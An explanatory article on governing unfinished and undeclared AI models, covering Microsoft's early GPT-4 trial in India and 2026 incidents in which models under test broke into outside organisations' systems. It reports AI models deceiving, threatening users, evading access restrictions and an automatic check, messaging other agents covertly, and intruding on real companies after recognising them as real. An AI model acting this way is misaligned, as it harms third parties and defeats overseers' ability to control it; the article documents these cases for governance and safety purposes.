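# Governance of unfinished or covertly developed AI models passed between developers

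## Unfinished and undeclared models, and how they change hands

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by calculating with billions of numbers. Building a leading model takes many months, and the team in charge often shares copies before the model is finished, for example with a business partner that wants to build on it or an outside laboratory that needs to test it. Other models reach users without the knowledge of the people who should have reviewed them, or with a false account of their origin. Governance of both kinds means the rules, technical barriers and records that determine who may use a model and on what terms.

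### What an early copy lacks

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts each time the model makes a mistake. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy, called a snapshot or checkpoint, is a working model whose behaviour depends on how far training had gone.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed the model an enormous quantity of text and other material. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about the world but simply continues whatever text it is given. Anyone who receives the model at this point gets the product of the most computing-intensive stage, before any training to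 follow instructions or refuse requests.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of material. Developers show the model good answers, or reward the answers they like and penalise the others. A model handed over after fine-tuning for usefulness, but before safety training, is more capable than the base model and will generally help with a harmful request as readily as with a harmless one. Safety training uses the same techniques to teach the model to refuse, which means giving an uninformative reply where an informative one could do damage. Testing then shows whether the training worked. A model passed on between safety training and testing may be sound, but the recipient has no evidence either way.

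This order is a simplification. Developers alternate between training and testing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may also train for usefulness and refusal at the same time. In that case, there may be no point at which the model is complete except for its safety training.

An early snapshot can differ greatly from the final model, as shown by the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The earliest snapshots were often incoherent and took on invented characters with undesirable goals. Many snapshots deferred too readily to harmful instructions, and early candidates would plan a terrorist attack when told to. Some of this happened because the team had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. After restoring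 the dataset and doing several rounds of further work, Anthropic judged the problem largely solved.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, had meanwhile examined one of the early snapshots. It found so much deception where deception was useful that it wrote "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Most of Apollo's scenarios instructed the model to pursue some goal at any cost, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary use, and Anthropic attributed most of the deception to the same excess of deference. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and used similar scenarios of its own to infer that the model had improved.

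Developers deliberately make some versions of a model without refusals. These "helpful-only" models comply with every request, so developers can measure abilities that refusals would hide. Anthropic used such a version of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to measure the model's knowledge of biological weapons. A helpful-only model may be finished, but it is as easy to misuse as an early snapshot. Bowen and colleagues warn that a thief or disloyal insider who obtained one would bypass every safeguard on the public product.

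Developers also use safeguards that are separate from the weights, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers, and monitoring of the model's use. Anthropic offers the same weights to the public as Claude Fable 5, with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards. Anyone who copied the weights of Fable 5 would therefore in effect have Mythos 5.

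### Two separate conditions

A model is unfinished if someone passes it on or uses it before its planned training, safety training or testing is complete. It is undeclared if someone trained or altered it without the knowledge of the body that should have reviewed it, or presents it with a false account of its origin or none at all. A model can be either one without being the other, as three invented cases show.

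- **Unfinished only.** A developer gives a maker of hospital software access to a snapshot two months before safety training ends. The safety committees of both firms know about it, and the contract lists the tests still to come.
- **Undeclared only.** A company takes another firm's released model, trains it further on legal texts, tests it thoroughly and sells it to a ministry as its own work from the ground up. The model may perform well. The ministry has nonetheless assessed a product with an invented history.
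- **Both.** An engineer copies a half-trained snapshot to a spare server, adapts it to sort customer complaints and puts it to work without telling the company's review committee.

More training and testing would fix an unfinished model but not an undeclared one, which lacks a true account. Both terms are relative. A model that the company's board knows about can still be undeclared to a regulator. "Unfinished" depends on what the developer planned, so a developer that plans no safety tests can finish a model without running any. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation in the documentation of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that its maker had released.

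### The routes

A handover is any act by which another party gains the weights of a model that is not publicly released, or access to it. With hosted access, the model stays on servers belonging to its owner or a contractor, and the recipient sends requests and gets answers. The owner can log the traffic and cut it off.

| Route | What passes | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Development partner | Hosted access, or the weights if the partner is to run or retrain the model | Access, yes. Weights, only if the partner deletes every copy |
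| Early customer | Normally hosted access | Yes, though the customer keeps the answers |
| Outside tester | Normally hosted access | Yes, though the tester keeps the findings |
| Sale or licence | Normally the weights | A sale, no. A licence can end, but deletion is hard to verify |
| Departing employee | Know-how, and the weights if the employee took a copy | Accounts, yes. Anything already taken or learned, no |
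| Leak | The weights, or credentials for hosted access | Weights, no. Credentials, yes |

A handover becomes permanent once the recipient has the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when anyone may download a model's weights, nobody can recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot see what people do with the model. A private recipient has signed a contract, which gives the owner someone to sue but does not bring back a copy. The owner may not even learn that a copy exists, since an intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged, as SecurityWeek noted in a 2024 article on weight security.

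Hosted access is easier to end, but customers can still use answers they have saved to train another model, a technique known as distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples, although they started from existing models. Some owners also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. The altered copy stays on the owner's servers, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which such fine-tuning undid a model's safety training.

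The usual problem with outside testers is that developers give them too little access. Bowen and colleagues found that in early 2025, independent evaluators mostly had hosted access to versions with the safeguards already on. They could judge how well those safeguards held, but not what someone could do with stolen weights and no safeguards.

An employee who leaves without any files can still take knowledge of how a developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) concerns the methods and design knowledge behind AI systems, some of which can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen. A competitor who gets only this knowledge still has to build the model, but can do so faster.

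Of the ways models change hands, leaks vary the most. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, reports that a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal xAI models in July 2025. A company can cancel exposed credentials within minutes of noticing the leak, but it has no similar way to undo the posting of weights on a public website.

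### Three controls

In an **institutional review**, a committee, board or public authority examines the evidence about a model and permits a use, refuses it or attaches conditions. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose two such bodies inside each leading company, an oversight board and a technical team, to supervise decisions about internal use (use of a model within the organisation that developed it).

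**Access control** determines who can reach the model. It includes passwords, isolated servers, logs, and tiered permissions based on what each person needs for their job. These controls apply to both the weights and hosted access, but once the weights are on another company's machines, access to them depends on that company's controls.

**Provenance tracking** addresses a third question, which is what the model is. Provenance is the record or evidence of where a model came from, including the earlier models, data and training steps used to make it and the parties that have held it. It can be documents kept from the start or traces an investigator later finds in the model.

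The controls depend on each other. If a committee approves a model based on a false history, its approval does not apply to the model it was given. An honest mix-up between snapshots has a similar effect. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 5 during training, then based its final judgement on the release candidate together with the trend up to that point. A partner with an earlier snapshot would have a model that this judgement did not directly cover. Good access control limits how many people such an error affects but does not correct it, and even a perfect provenance record does not prevent anyone from using the model.

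### Why release is a late place to start

Many developers' safety policies have centred on tests shortly before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, argues against relying on such tests and includes METR's own past work in the criticism. Pre-release testing, it argues, suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can endanger other people as soon as it exists, so testing it just before release is too late. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse the model, and a model that acts autonomously may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly during training.

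According to METR, a company can end customers' misuse of a model by taking it offline, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. That risk is even harder to end once the weights are handed over, since each recipient is another place to steal them from and may guard them less well than the developer did.

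The period before release can also be long. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. METR wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants better forecasts of what a model will be able to do, stronger protection of weights, and more openness about how companies make decisions. It would keep pre-release testing, which it considers probably necessary but insufficient.

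However, review takes time, and a training run can leave many snapshots that nobody will ever use. Most prototypes are probably harmless. Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to the most advanced systems, arguing that small, specialised ones seldom pose severe risks. AI Frontiers, which favours more oversight, concedes that strict security can slow development and deter good staff, and would leave basic models largely alone. A rule that made every early handover difficult would also obstruct outside testers. Apollo, for example, was able to warn Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had given it an unfinished version.

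So it seems sensible to review a model when its situation changes, such as at a handover or its first wide internal use, with the depth of review depending on how capable the model is. But somebody has to test a prototype to learn that it is harmless. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several snapshots. It skipped the more resource-intensive tests with human participants because it judged that the model did not go beyond what Mythos 5 could already do. This was a reasonable way to save resources, but it relied on the developer's own judgement.

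## The early GPT-4 that OpenAI gave Microsoft

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. The year before, its main business partner, Microsoft, had tested the model on users of the Bing search engine in India. According to The New Yorker, Microsoft did so without completing a safety review that the two companies had agreed on. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. OpenAI had shared the model voluntarily, and a body to review it already existed.

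### The joint safety board

Microsoft (2023) described that body, the Deployment Safety Board, in an October 2023 statement for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had worked together since 2019 and set up the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required such a review. They agreed that a model that reached certain levels of capability had to go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means use in another product, such as a search engine built on OpenAI's model.

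Staff prepare detailed documents for the board on how they have identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. These can include results from outside evaluations and from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then reviews the finished product without OpenAI. At this second stage, Microsoft can add safeguards such as content filters and measure whether they work.

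Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, but did not say when the review took place or which version it covered. The statement is also Microsoft's own account, written almost a year after the events in India. The 2022 rules may have been worded differently.

### Complaints from India

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India before GPT-4 existed. It told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun trying out a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said that the chatbot, code-named Sydney, had been running in several markets for a year. So Microsoft seems to have connected a much newer model to an existing trial at some point in 2022.

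On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained about the chatbot on a Microsoft support forum. As Willison points out in *Notes from Bing Chat*, this was a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. The user, whom Fortune (2023) names as Gupta, posted an exchange in which the chatbot wrote "You are irrelevant and doomed" and claimed that nobody would believe a complaint. When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this a "futile and desperate attempt". Fortune could not authenticate the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

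Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the forum's customer service representative seemed to have no idea what the complaints were about and asked whether this was "a Bing issue". Futurism reported that the posts attracted little notice until February 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to them. By then, Parakhin had claimed that the trial produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

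A few forum posts cannot show how often the chatbot behaved like this. Semafor's reporter forgave executives for overlooking the posts, but thought Microsoft should have expected trouble. In 2016 the company had withdrawn another chatbot less than 24 hours after launch because it was posting racist and sexist messages. A trial with real users improves safety only if their complaints reach someone who can act on them. In this trial, even the person answering the complaints apparently did not know about the product.

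### The warning and the launch

Microsoft put OpenAI's early model into Bing even though OpenAI had reportedly warned it about doing so. The warning specifically mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' summary of an article in The Wall Street Journal.

On 28 February, three weeks after the launch, Fortune (2023) asked why OpenAI might have encouraged Microsoft to use the more powerful model if OpenAI knew that users might find its behaviour disturbing. OpenAI could have both encouraged Microsoft and warned it to wait, since a developer may want a partner to use its best model and still want more time to train it. In that case, OpenAI's warning was advice about timing, and Microsoft could treat it as such.

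Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited number of people. Within days they were publishing strange conversations with it. The chatbot told Digital Trends that it wanted to be human. On 16 February, Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote that a conversation in which it called itself Sydney had left him "deeply unsettled". Two days later, both companies were trying to calm users' fears, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*.

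Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may well have been right, but Microsoft had already tried the chatbot outside the lab. If Gupta's post is authentic, the same kind of hostility had appeared in that trial almost three months earlier.

Microsoft responded to the published conversations by limiting chats to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months ago*. It later relaxed the limit. In its October statement, Microsoft said the limit was meant to reduce "conversational drift", in which a long conversation wanders away from the intended behaviour. It also listed filters, links to sources, and standing instructions for the model. None of these measures requires changing the weights, so a company that runs the service can introduce them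 quickly. Microsoft could have done the same in India, or switched the trial off, if anyone at the company had recognised the problem.

Before launching the product, Microsoft, by its own account, worked with OpenAI on extensive adversarial testing of the model, and its own experts then tested the application over numerous rounds. Some testers looked for problems that might come up in ordinary, well-meaning use. Journalists still found the problem within days, and the earlier testing makes that more worrying for anyone who relies on tests before release.

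The Decoder found contradictions between the launch and Microsoft's published principles for responsible AI, but it also offered a defence. It argued that if large models can benefit society only when their makers develop them together with society, an early public trial is part of that development. This defence is reasonable for the February preview, whose users knew they were trying something new. It is weaker for India if people there did not know they were using GPT-4, as Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says.

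### The missing clearance

The claim that Microsoft lacked approval for the India test emerged after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later wrote a book about him, titled *The Optimist* according to Business Today (2025). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman did not tell the directors.

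Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave more detail in The New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. As Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

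According to Madhyamam, the investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, including memos by two senior figures at OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. These sources are strong support for the article as a whole but weaker support for this episode. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so notes from his time there cannot document a test in 2022. McCauley's encounter and Hilton's remark both concern how OpenAI treated the news, not what happened inside Microsoft. Hagey's account supports the claim, though she and The New Yorker may have relied on some of the same people.

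Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the India tests, but the company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing there. Madhyamam dates this reversal to after The New Yorker's article, though its report alone is weak evidence for the date. The confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, covers the use of GPT-4 but does not address the board's approval. Madhyamam includes no reply from OpenAI or Altman about the test.

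Accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that its leaders did not hear of it at the time. Perhaps more junior staff gave the advice, or the outlet confused that advice with the later warning about Bing. Business Today, in its passage on India, writes that OpenAI itself released GPT-4 without full board approval. The accounts closest to the original reporting agree that Microsoft ran the test, that the safety review was incomplete and that Altman did not tell the directors.

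Former OpenAI leaders have since testified about the safety board in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, brought against the company. According to Courthouse News, McCauley said in a deposition that Altman had once told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the Deployment Safety Board, when only one had. The summary of Hagey's book appears to describe the same episode. It dates Altman's statement to winter 2022, calls the three items "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and says another director, Helen Toner, discovered the truth.

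Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that in a separate incident, Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati answered "no".

The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle what the safety board had approved. The reported testimony makes it more plausible that models could miss the review without the directors finding out, but it does not prove the claim about India.

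### Which model it was

Nobody has publicly established which snapshot Microsoft used in India. A summary of Hagey's account refers to "GPT-4", while the passage from The New Yorker refers to "an early version of ChatGPT". OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release, as Stix and colleagues noted, so a version existed by about September 2022. That fits a test late that year, but OpenAI could have had many snapshots by then.

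GPT-4 may not have produced the messages Gupta received. Older models had powered the Indian chat feature since 2020, and Microsoft could have been sending different users to different models. The complaint is therefore good evidence that a Microsoft chatbot misbehaved in November 2022, but much weaker evidence about any particular snapshot of GPT-4.

Published accounts also conflict on whether the model had safety training. According to one, workers picked the better of two answers, and Microsoft's copy of the model learned from hundreds of thousands of these choices. According to another, Microsoft released Sydney to the public without safety training. The difference matters because a model that has had no training in how to behave needs different treatment from one whose training failed.

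Sydney's behaviour does not show whether the model had safety training. A chatbot might threaten people because it never had such training, or because its training covered short exchanges and failed in long ones. Microsoft's standing instructions and the web pages supplied by the search engine could also have contributed. The limit on conversation length suggests that Microsoft considered long conversations at least part of the problem.

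A reviewer would have needed an exact identifier for the snapshot, a list of the training it had received, and test results for that version. With only a record that the board had approved "GPT-4", the reviewer could not have known whether the approval applied to the copy in India.

### What the review could reach

The rules Microsoft described in 2023 leave it unclear who could insist on a review. Crossing a capability threshold triggers one, but somebody first has to measure the model and report the result. In Microsoft's description, the two companies do this, and no outside party can require a review. If Murati's testimony is right, at least one senior executive also treated the review as something lawyers could waive. The people who want to use a model can therefore have a large say in whether the board ever sees it.

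Under the 2023 wording, the limited trial looks like downstream deployment, because it put the model into a Microsoft product and let members of the public use it, however few. Microsoft could argue that it was still testing the chatbot and had not released it, but the wording gives this argument little support, and The New Yorker also wrote that Microsoft had "released" the model. Whether a handover or trial of this kind legally counts as deployment is a separate question that depends on the statute.

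It makes sense to exempt some trials from full review, because developers would otherwise learn less about their models before launch, and Scott was probably right that some faults appear only in real use. A board could let a few informed volunteers try a snapshot after a brief check, and keep the full review for ordinary customers. The users in India seem to have been closer to ordinary customers, because they were using a search engine and the support staff could not tell them what they were talking to.

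thezvi argues that even a small trial can have lasting effects, and that the Indian test helped embed the idea of Sydney in the text that later models train on. He does not measure this effect. The February launch, which newspapers covered widely, must have produced far more writing about Sydney than a handful of forum posts did.

Approval also has to cover later changes to the model. A partner that receives the weights can fine-tune them, and as Bowen and colleagues pointed out, fine-tuning can undo safety training. Under the 2023 procedure, the joint board reviews the model first, and Microsoft alone then reviews the product. If Microsoft altered the model between the two reviews, it would be judging its own changes, unless the altered version counted as a new model and went back to the board. McCauley's testimony suggests that people at OpenAI expected each version to need its own approval,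 since there would otherwise have been little point in telling the directors that all three variants had passed.

Who could have stopped Microsoft is the hardest part of the arrangement to assess. Microsoft's description of the board includes no rule for disagreements between the partners. Even hosted access would have given OpenAI less control than usual, because OpenAI was developing its models on supercomputers run by Microsoft, the company it might have needed to cut off. Running the machines did not give Microsoft permission to use every snapshot, but it meant that OpenAI probably depended more on agreements, and less on technical barriers, than a developer with its own data centres would.

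Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which Scott chaired with the company's president, Brad Smith, had the authority to intervene and existed to make difficult decisions like this one. But it could act only on what it knew, and its members had commercial reasons to want the new Bing out quickly. OpenAI's directors had less of a commercial motive but no authority over Microsoft. If they had known about the test, they could have told Altman to object to it or to withhold later models, but according to The New Yorker, nobody told them at the time.

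This leaves the contract as the main means of control. If a partner's licence covers only finished models, the developer can hold back a snapshot by not declaring it finished, but if it covers everything the developer trains, the partner may have a right to the snapshot before anyone has tested it. OpenAI could have enforced the board's decisions with a clause that let Microsoft use each version only after the board had approved it. Microsoft's account of the board mentions no such clause. Without one, a Microsoft team that skipped the review would have broken the companies' agreed procedure but might still have had the right to use the model.

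## Unreleased models under test in 2026

In 2026, models under test harmed organisations that had no connection to them, whereas the people who complained about Microsoft's chatbot in India were using a Microsoft product. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI ran the most serious of these tests itself. Most of the other intrusions happened after developers gave an outside firm, Irregular, access to their models.

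Some of these models were prototypes that the public has never used. Others were released models running without their usual safeguards. They all worked as agents, meaning they used software tools over many steps without a person directing each one.

### The model OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

OpenAI trained one unreleased model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited group of staff was also using the model under monitoring, and that it behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not revealed.

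In one case, OpenAI set the model to work on a public contest in training small language models and told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it. Only a training technique got out, but OpenAI could not recall it, just as it could not have recalled copied weights.

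In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and disguised a credential so that an automatic check would not detect it. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused internal use, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. This makes false alarms easy to dismiss, but the user wants the task finished and may not be the best judge of a real alarm.

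OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions with the new safeguards and caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It rated everything the monitor missed as low severity, including a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines without good reason, though a stricter reviewer might have disagreed. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

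An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon saw the pause as a good sign because the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this slowed its own research. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes this view but notes that no law required OpenAI to act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed a much worse incident the next day. It had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in this test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the tasks. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

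Most of the agents' activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with safeguards, accounted for less of the activity.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described the evaluation as routine testing. The company had tested the agents' isolated environment, or sandbox, and was solely responsible for it. But some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI concluded that agents facing seemingly impossible tasks rarely gave up and sometimes took greater risks.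 A reviewer could have asked in advance what an agent was supposed to do when it could not solve a task.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that come with OpenAI's public products and without the second model that checks risky actions. OpenAI did not run its monitors of the agents' written reasoning either. Its reason for removing the filters does not explain this omission, because a monitor that only raises an alarm would not have lowered the score.

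By then OpenAI was monitoring most of its internal coding agents and had built the new monitor for the long-horizon model. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left such safeguards off because the test concerned cybersecurity. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the July version might have done less well.

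OpenAI staff had also noticed warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff let the run continue. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline and removed the agents' credentials. It resumed the cybersecurity tests two days later. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

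Some of the problems began in training, so even a careful review just before the test would have come late. OpenAI found that one of the prototype's training runs had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and that this behaviour became more common as the run went on. The prototype had also trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet.

After the incident, OpenAI had to find every copy of the prototype and its relatives. It reported that it had shut down the family's workloads and locked the weights by 23 July, and it stopped training models derived from the prototype on 25 July. Four days later, it found another snapshot from the same family still in use, though with little traffic. OpenAI controlled all the machines involved and was searching them. If it had given partners snapshots, it would also have needed accurate records from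 each of them.

### The tests by Irregular

Irregular builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Like OpenAI, the developers switched off safeguards to measure the models' raw ability. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they had it because of an error.

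The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported that Irregular had confirmed the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. Anthropic had already named Irregular in its report on its three breaches, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which attributed the internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

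The Anthropic models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They ran without filters or the usual monitoring, but had completed their safety training. Anthropic had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the models at first treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. In one scenario, the fictional company shared its name with a real website.

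Opus 4.7 continued attacking after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but dismissed the suspicion, and published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic sees the newest model's behaviour as a reason for cautious optimism, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

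Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with publicly available login details it had found. Google said the model stopped in all three cases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one outside organisation's systems. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's safeguards, containment and detection of unusual behaviour were adequate, and how the company authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

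Irregular ran the test environment and made the error. It stressed that the models had not escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In the same article, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". But the developers had approved tests without safeguards because they assumed the environment was closed, which they could have checked. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies should have caught the problem, and said it was handling the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

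### Detection and disclosure

| Case | Who found the problem | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | OpenAI | 20 July, at least ten weeks after the GitHub posting |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI separately | 21 July, ten days after the break-in began |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic models | Anthropic | 30 July, at least three months after the earliest intrusion |
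| Irregular's test of an OpenAI model | Irregular | 4 August |
| Irregular's test of a Meta model | Irregular | 5 August |
| Irregular's tests of Google models | Irregular told Google in late July | September, about four months after the intrusions |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked but did not know by whom. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed the connection the next day. It acted quickly once it knew, but one of its teams had first seen agents on the internet about eight weeks earlier.

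Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found the intrusions within a day or so. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them in the preceding months, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. A developer can keep records of what its model does while a tester uses it, but nobody had read these records closely enough to find the intrusions earlier.

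Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told other developers around the same time. Meta, for example, learned of its case from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. So OpenAI's disclosure seems to have led to the discovery of several other intrusions through Anthropic's review.

Google notified the three companies whose systems Gemini had entered during a cybersecurity test, but said it did not need to announce the intrusions publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed the intrusions only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. It is good that Gemini stopped, but it had already entered the companies' systems without permission. Other developers can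 also learn where to look for similar problems from an incident that did little damage.

### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests and, according to Semafor's source, does not plan to restore access until it has a new process for containing the models.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company was also responding to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety policy. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as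 the models become more capable.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If the alert on 27 June had counted as severe, the staff on call would have needed a reason under this rule to let the run continue.

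OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the repairs. Both groups could be more useful before the next test. The company plans to evaluate models throughout their development, including those it will use only internally, which would bring research prototypes under review even if no one intends to sell them.

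These are mostly a company's own commitments. Some members of the US Congress want to go further. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a bill that would let the government suspend the internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### A safety case for a model that is still changing

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough to go ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A safety case for a finished product can rely on tests of the version customers will get, but a model's weights keep changing during training, so each test result applies to an earlier version of the model.

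In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compared audits of a model's behaviour with audits of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. They judged that findings about the model go out of date fastest, and that auditing the model may be infeasible when a developer is changing it rapidly before release. Controls on access and monitoring change more slowly, and rules about who makes decisions change slowest.

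Testers may not get to examine the final version of a model, even shortly before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around all the relevant safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

A safety case for a training run would have to cover future snapshots of the model. The developer would need to estimate how capable the model might become before the next check, and show that its containment would hold if that estimate were too low. It could not rely on the argument that the model is too weak to do harm, since many tests exist to find out whether that is true. OpenAI had validated its sandbox before July, but the agents still got out through previously unknown flaws. A convincing case would assume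 that at least one barrier fails and show what would stop the model next.

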